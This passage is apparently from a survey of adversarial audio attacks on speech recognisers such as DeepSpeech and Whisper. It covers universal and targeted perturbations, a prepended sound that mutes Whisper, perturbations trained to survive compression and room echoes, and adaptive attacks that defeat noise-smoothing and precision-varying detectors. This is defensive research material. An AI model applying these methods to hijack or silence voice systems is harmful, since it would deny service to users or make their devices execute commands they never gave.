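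A simplified model gives an idea of the difference. Suppose every mutation replaces one character of the transcript, picked at random, with another of the 27 possible symbols (26 letters and the space), and the search keeps only changes that help. The target "open every window right now" has 27 characters. When $k$ of them are still wrong, a mutation picks one of those with probability $k/27$ and gives it the right symbol with probability $1/26$. If all 27 are wrong at the start, the expected number of mutations is

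$$\sum_{k=1}^{27} \frac{27 \times 26}{k} \approx 2{,}700$$

A targeted attacker needs 702 mutations on average just to correct the last wrong character. An untargeted attacker who wants to spoil three of the five words in "please lock the front door" needs about four, if each mutation is equally likely to hit any word.

The search doesn't have to guess the whole sentence at once, so it needs far fewer than $10^{26}$ tries. But this model of the search greatly understates the difficulty of a targeted attack. Most small changes to real audio leave the transcript unchanged, so those queries give the attacker no information. The changes that do alter the transcript often affect several characters, and when most of the target is already right, they are more likely to break correct characters than to fix the last wrong one. A short command has fewer characters to fix and fewer to protect. For a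 three-letter word, the same formula gives 143 mutations.

An attacker can also use queries to build a proxy, by collecting the hidden model's transcripts of many recordings and training another recogniser to imitate them. Chen and colleagues point out that this is harder for speech than for images because recognisers need much more training data. They describe an earlier attack whose perturbations transferred poorly from such a proxy until the attackers combined it with a large open-source recogniser. Using the code from that attack, Chen and colleagues succeeded with two short commands, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", against two commercial services.

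## Perturbations that must survive other recordings, noise, playback and defences

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker computed a perturbation for one recording and gave the recogniser exactly the resulting file. The problem is harder if the attacker wants to reuse the perturbation on other speech, or can't control what happens to the audio before it reaches the recogniser. The perturbation then has to work for a whole range of inputs, so the attacker lowers the average loss over that range:

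$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; T \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ L(f(T(x+\delta)), t) \big]$$

Here $D$ is a collection of recordings, $\mathcal{T}$ is a collection of distortions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices from both. For a universal perturbation, the recording $x$ varies and $T$ leaves the audio unchanged. For an attack through a loudspeaker, the recording is fixed and $T$ is the effect of a randomly chosen room. An untargeted attacker instead maximises the average loss on each recording's true text. Computing the full average at every step would take too long, so at each step the attacker usually draws one or a few recordings or distortions at random and follows their gradient.

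An exact sentence tolerates less variation than a garbled one. Suppose a perturbation makes a recogniser write the 27 characters of "open every window right now", and a little background noise then changes each character with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The sentence survives with probability

$$0.98^{27} \approx 0.58$$

If the perturbation had only garbled the transcript, the same noise would change about one character in every two transcripts and leave the text garbled. Noise could undo an untargeted attack only by turning most of the wrong words back into the right ones. Any mistakes the noise itself causes help the untargeted attacker but hurt the targeted one.

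A targeted attacker can make the target sentence more robust by raising each symbol's score further above the alternatives, but this usually takes a louder perturbation. Reusing the perturbation on other speech is also difficult, because the same added sound must make recordings of "please lock the front door" and "a great saint" transcribe as the same text, even though each recording needs different changes. An untargeted attack meant only to deny service can cause a different error in each recording.

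### One untargeted perturbation for any recording

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, made a single nine-second sound that garbled most recordings when they added it to them. They attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech with white-box access and built the perturbation up gradually from 5,000 recordings in Common Voice:

1. Add the current perturbation to the next recording and transcribe it.
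2. If the attack has changed less than half of the characters, search for a small extra perturbation that raises the CTC loss until it has.
3. Add the extra part to the universal perturbation, and cut back any sample that exceeds the permitted size.
4. Repeat until the perturbation garbles enough recordings in a separate set.

They counted a recording as garbled if the edits needed to get from the recogniser's original transcript to the new one exceeded half the original's length. This is a much stricter test than a single misspelling. The table gives the results on recordings that they had not used to build the perturbation:

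| Largest permitted sample | Relative peak level | Recordings garbled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −42 dB | 56% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% |

Random noise with the same peak amplitude garbled far fewer recordings. At −32 dB, the single perturbation used for all recordings was about as quiet as Carlini and Wagner's targeted perturbations against the same recogniser a year earlier. Those averaged −31 dB before refinement, and each worked on only one recording.

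Nafez and colleagues describe universal perturbations as giving up some effectiveness on each recording in return for reuse. For example, in 2022 Olivier and Raj trained one 30-second perturbation to make Whisper medium mistake speech in any of seven languages for Serbian. They trained it on ten sentences from each language, going through all 70 sentences 2,000 times. On new recordings, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language, at an SNR of almost 40 dB. Perturbations computed for single recordings did more damage even though they were quieter, at an SNR of 45 dB.

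Training the universal perturbation took 140,000 gradient steps, while attacking a single recording takes 30. If each step takes the same amount of computation, the universal version saves computation only after about 4,700 recordings. But the attacker can do all the training in advance, so a universal perturbation can be used on live speech. *DUAP* describes a later untargeted method, AdvDDoS, that trains its universal perturbation on several models at once so that it also transfers to hidden ones.

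### One target for any recording

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu et al., 2021) gives the most direct comparison of targeted and untargeted universal perturbations. The attacked models were an encoder-decoder model, a transducer and a CTC model, all with the same type of encoder, so they differed mainly in how they turned its output into text. Lu and colleagues trained each four-second perturbation on the 281,241 recordings in LibriSpeech's training set, and either added it to the start of the speech or played it before the speech began, which they call prepending.

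The first four columns of figures below show how often new recordings produced exactly the target, which was either an empty transcript or "thank you". The last column gives the WER under an untargeted attack based on the method of Neekhara and colleagues:

| Recogniser | Empty, added | "thank you", added | Empty, prepended | "thank you", prepended | WER, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 99% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 76% |
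| Transducer | 15% | 2% | 41% | 36% | 88% |
| CTC | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 106% |

The CTC model was the hardest to attack with a target, even though its transcripts were the easiest to garble. Lu and colleagues don't report how loud the untargeted perturbations were, so the last column may not compare the models at equal loudness. A tight limit on loudness can't explain the targeted failures, though, because the researchers let the perturbation use the full range of a 16-bit file. When they added a perturbation to speech for the transducer and the CTC model, it peaked at twice the level of the speech.

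The attack worked on the encoder-decoder model because of its attention mechanism. Attention normally moves through the recording as the decoder produces text, but under attack it stayed on the first few seconds, where the perturbation was. The decoder output the target and its end token without reaching the speech. CTC models and transducers process the audio frame by frame, so they still transcribe whatever follows the four-second perturbation. Against the transducer, the success rate of an added perturbation fell sharply once recordings were longer than four seconds.

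When Lu and colleagues prepended the perturbation instead, the attack's success rate on the transducer hardly depended on the recording's length. Four seconds of silence before the speech raised the WER by at most seven points on any of the three models, so the delay alone did not cause the failures. The researchers suspect that the sound puts the decoder into a bad internal state before the speech begins. They think the CTC model resisted the attack because it predicts each frame's symbol independently of the others.

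The perturbation also has to be louder for a more demanding target. The following results are for prepended sounds on the encoder-decoder model:

| Target | Exact match | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | over 99% | −31 dB |
| "hello" | over 99% | −24 dB |
| "thank you" | over 99% | −24 dB |
| "carpe diem" | 96% | −11 dB |
| "to be or not to be" | 67% | −18 dB |

The sounds that Lu and colleagues trained resembled the target phrase when played, so the attack may work partly by giving the recogniser something close to the spoken phrase. They did not try to make the perturbation inaudible. When they attacked the transducer to make it output an empty transcript, limiting the perturbation's peak to −18 dB cut the success rate from 41% to 3%.

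Lu and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation made for one recording would work on others. They computed five perturbations for the encoder-decoder model, each meant to make a single recording produce an empty transcript. When they added these to LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, the average success rate was 0.7%, even though an empty transcript was the easiest target available. Training a perturbation on many recordings raised the rate to 99%.

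They considered untargeted attacks less impressive because some of the original text often survives. In one of their high-WER examples, the transcript still ended correctly with "anything else he said".

### Muting Whisper

An empty transcript is an even easier target on Whisper, because the attack has to make the model output only one token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a 0.64-second sound that acts like the spoken form of Whisper's end token. When they put it before speech, Whisper produced an empty transcript over 97% of the time. The sound also worked on other speech datasets and on speech tasks other than transcription.

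With $a$ for the sound and $a \oplus x$ for the sound followed by a recording, the attacker looks for

$$\max_a \sum_{x \in D} \ln \Pr(\text{first token} = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x)$$

Muting is a targeted attack that also causes complete denial of service. It avoids most of what makes targeted attacks hard, because no later token can change the result. Its success therefore doesn't show that one short sound could make Whisper write an arbitrary sentence.

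*Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, a 2025 follow-up, tested how quiet and short the sound could be on two English-only versions of Whisper, small and tiny. Raina and colleagues had recommended capping each sample's amplitude at 0.02, where full volume is 1. The follow-up found that a cap of 0.005, which is 12 dB quieter, still worked, and that the sound could be cut to about 0.4 seconds. With the lower cap and the original length, the sound muted the small model on 95% of recordings and the tiny model on 80%.

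None of these sounds muted the other model. In 2024, Raina and colleagues had made a sound that worked on more than one version of Whisper, but only by training it on several versions together.

The follow-up also tested a looser goal, making the model output an end token anywhere in the first few tokens. This silenced 98% of recordings on the tiny model but only 23% on the small one, where the search had not converged. Another table in the paper gives conflicting figures for this attack, and some of its entries seem to be swapped between the two models. Most of the experiments were run only once, so the exact limits are uncertain.

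### Noise and MP3 compression

A targeted perturbation for a single recording is usually fragile. Carlini and Wagner found in 2018 that a small amount of random noise destroyed the target transcript, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech. Their search makes this likely because it tends to stop when some target symbols score only slightly higher than the alternatives. If the target symbol scores 0.48 in a frame and another symbol scores 0.46, lowering the target's score by 0.03 is enough to change the text.

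To make the perturbation survive, they included the noise in the optimisation and averaged over many random samples of it. For noise at −30 dB, the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or 3.2 times the amplitude. An average perturbation that originally peaked at 282, for speech that peaks at 10,000, would then peak at about 890.

To survive MP3 compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, which would raise its peak to about 1,590. MP3 discards and rounds parts of the sound, so its output changes in jumps and gives the attacker no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner used a straight-through estimator, which runs the compression normally when computing the transcript but treats the audio as unchanged when computing the gradient. Each step was slightly wrong, but the errors averaged out enough for the attack to work.

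In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), Olivier and Raj later measured how MP3 compression affected both kinds of attack on DeepSpeech2. With compression, the targeted perturbation had to be 11 dB louder, which lowered its SNR from 27 to 16 dB, and 3% of the target words were still wrong. An untargeted attack that destroyed the whole transcript needed a perturbation only 5 dB louder, which lowered its SNR from 25 to 20 dB.

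This is some of the best evidence that perturbations are more fragile when they must produce an exact sentence, since both attacks were tested against the same model and the same distortion. The 5 dB figure is approximate, because the untargeted results come from a few fixed noise levels and PGD may have missed quieter perturbations.

### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

A recording that travels through the air changes much more than one that passes through a compressor. The loudspeaker and microphone alter some frequencies, the room adds background noise, and the sound also reaches the microphone as echoes from the walls. A list of numbers $r$, called the room's impulse response, describes these echoes. If $v$ is the sound that the loudspeaker plays, the microphone receives

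$$(v * r)_i = \sum_j r_j \, v_{i-j}$$

In a room with echoes, each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the present sample and earlier ones. If an echo arrives one sample late at half strength, a perturbation of +100, −100, +100, −100 becomes +100, −50, +50, −50, while a steady +100 becomes +150 after the first sample. The echo weakens the alternating pattern and strengthens the steady one, and a different room would change them differently.

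Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018 that their targeted examples stopped working when played over the air. A year later, Qin and colleagues tried to solve this for Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser. They simulated 1,000 rooms with random sizes, echo times, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. At each step, they passed the altered recording through one of these rooms before computing the loss on the target.

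They first reduced the perturbation as far as they could while it still worked in a single random room. Then they raised the cap on its samples by 300 or 400 and trained it further until it worked in several random rooms at once. They tested the results on 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms:

| Recording played in the simulated rooms | Exact match | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, scored against the true text | 31% | 15% |
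| Targeted attack without room training | 0% | – |
| Room training, cap raised by 300 | 63% | 14% |
| Room training, cap raised by 400 | 65% | 14% |
| Room training (300) with masking | 50% | 23% |

When not trained for room echoes, the same type of attack succeeded on every recording in digital form but on none once simulated echoes were added. Training for the echoes restored the success rate to about two thirds. The echoes alone raised the word error rate (WER) on clean speech from about 4% to 15%, which would have given an untargeted attacker an advantage from the start.

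The perturbations also became easy to hear. Listeners heard noise in 6% of the clean recordings, in all of the adversarial recordings made with room training, and in 83% of those made with both room training and masking. With digital files, masking had reduced that figure almost to the level of clean speech. Qin and colleagues say their attack still doesn't fully work through a real loudspeaker.

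Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, had more success with real equipment. They also simulated echoes and noise during optimisation, and report a 100% success rate through loudspeakers and by radio. None of their listeners heard the target phrase. But according to Qin and colleagues, the target phrases were two or three words long, and the attack did not work for full sentences. The perturbations were also often much larger, and one was louder than the original audio.

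Playback may weaken an untargeted attack very little. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues tested their attack, which rebuilds speech from altered features, on 100 English sentences from three speakers. They played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it with smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for the attacked versions. The second figure was about as high as in their digital test, which used different recordings. They describe using the same procedure as for digital files and don't mention training the attack for room acoustics.

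This test used a single indoor setup at a fixed volume, with the phone facing the loudspeaker, and Liao and colleagues call it an initial validation. Besides having a different goal from the targeted attacks, the attack changes the whole speech signal instead of adding a faint one, which may be why it survives playback. A fair test would play targeted and untargeted versions of one attack in the same room.

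### Defending by adding noise

Targeted attacks are fragile, so a defender can disrupt them by distorting every recording. But the distortion may break the attacker's sentence without recovering what the speaker said, which leaves the user without a usable transcript. The defence may also work only against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who does know can use the expected-loss objective to include the defence in the optimisation, so a fair test has to use an attack adapted in this way.

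Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the audio before transcription. The noise is much louder than the perturbation, so the noisy versions of the clean and the attacked recording are statistically very similar, and the recogniser should transcribe them alike. However, the noise also causes errors on ordinary speech. Olivier and Raj (2021) reduced these errors by either training DeepSpeech2 further on noisy speech or filtering out the noise before transcription.

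They also transcribed 16 noisy copies of each recording and combined the transcripts by voting on each word. Suppose three copies give "police lock the front door", "please look the front door" and "please lock the font door". Each contains an error, but the most common word at each position gives "please lock the front door". A vote on whole sentences would fail here because all three differ, and in Olivier and Raj's tests 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts.

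They adapted their attacks by averaging the gradient over 16 random samples of noise and using a straight-through estimator for the filter. The targeted attacker could make the perturbation as loud as necessary:

| Version of DeepSpeech2 | WER without attack | SNR of the targeted attack | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 27 dB | 0% |
| Weaker noise, further training | 11% | 14 dB | 8% |
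| Weaker noise, filter | 17% | 10 dB | 4% |
| Stronger noise, further training | 14% | 8 dB | 6% |
| Stronger noise, filter | 31% | 5 dB | 6% |

Olivier and Raj summarise this as needing perturbations ten times larger to get a partial transcription of the target, with some errors remaining. The perturbations are about 4 to 7 times larger for the weaker noise and 9 to 13 times larger for the stronger noise. At 5 to 14 dB, anyone would hear the attack.

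Denial of service also became harder, but by less. To destroy the whole transcript, an untargeted attack needed an SNR of 10 to 15 dB, compared with 25 dB before, which means a perturbation 3 to 6 times larger. Against untargeted perturbations at 20 dB or quieter, smoothing lowered the WER by 20 to 50 points, so it recovers part of the true text, although many words remain wrong.

On Whisper, the recovery looked better. In 2022, Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on the multilingual base model with untargeted PGD:

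| Whisper base | WER without attack | WER at 40 dB | WER at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Weaker noise | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Stronger noise | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Smoothing restored most of the words but nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech, and more noise made every result worse. Olivier and Raj don't say whether they adapted this attack to the defence, so the figures may overstate how well the defence works.

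Smoothing can also give a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the WER of the transcript against a sentence $s$ stays below $k$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is greater than one half. Olivier and Raj proved that the WER then still stays below $k$ more than half of the time under any perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

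where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee covers untargeted attacks, and so also any target whose WER against $s$ is $k$ or more.

The guarantee covers only very small perturbations, however. For $p = 0.99$ the limit is $2.33\,\sigma$, while the noise has a total size of about $\sigma\sqrt{48{,}000} \approx 219\,\sigma$ over three seconds. The perturbation must therefore be about 94 times smaller than the noise, or 39 dB quieter. If the noise is 12 dB below the speech, the guarantee holds only for perturbations at an SNR above about 51 dB, whereas the attacks on DeepSpeech2 were at 25 to 27 dB. Checking the condition also takes thousands of transcriptions per recording, which Olivier and Raj consider impractical for large models.

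Simpler filters may help against particular attacks. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* found that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, weakened the muting sound most with a cutoff of 6,500 to 7,000 hertz. A standard form of telephone compression had no effect. The paper didn't test an attacker who trains the sound to pass through the filter.

### Defending by changing the numerical precision

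Computers can run a neural network with more or fewer digits per number. This barely affects the transcript of ordinary speech, but Pizarro and colleagues found in 2026 that it often breaks a targeted attack. Their defence, precision-varying prediction, picks one of three number formats at random for each recording. They attacked each recogniser in one format and then measured how often the target failed to appear exactly under random formats:

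| Recogniser | Targets broken | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 35% to 45% | 10% to 13% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 41% to 66% | 19% to 41% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 31% to 55% | 19% to 37% |
| Whisper | 28% to 51% | 28% to 52% |

The defence picks the format that the attacker used one time in three, so it can hardly stop more than two thirds of the attacks from producing their target transcriptions. It barely reduces accuracy on most of the models. The exception was one recurrent model, whose word error rate on clean speech doubled from 2.9% to 5.8% in one of the formats.

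Pizarro and colleagues measured errors only against the target, so their results don't show whether the true text came back. For the CTC models it mostly can't have, because the transcripts kept about nine in ten of the target's words on average, and roughly seven in ten even when they didn't match the target exactly. The speaker's own words were still missing from those failed attacks. On Whisper, a transcript that didn't match the target usually had almost nothing in common with it, so it could have been the true text or a different mistake.

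The defence also fails against an attacker who knows about it. Pizarro and colleagues optimised perturbations for all three formats together, and these produced every target transcription.

They also used the formats to detect attacks. The detector transcribes a recording in all three formats and flags it if the transcripts differ more than they normally would. Its score is the probability that the transcripts of an attacked recording differ more than those of a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the CTC and recurrent models and 0.75 to 0.86 on the Transformer and Whisper. It scored below 0.5 against the adapted attack.

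Combining it with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty about its output did not stop the adapted attack either, but did make the attack much more audible. In the strictest version, the segmental SNR on German recordings fell from 17–19 dB to between −1 and 4 dB, so the perturbation was nearly as loud as the speech.

A detector can block a false transcript but can't recover the correct one. If the system rejects every recording the detector flags, an untargeted attacker can leave the user without a transcript just by getting the recording flagged.
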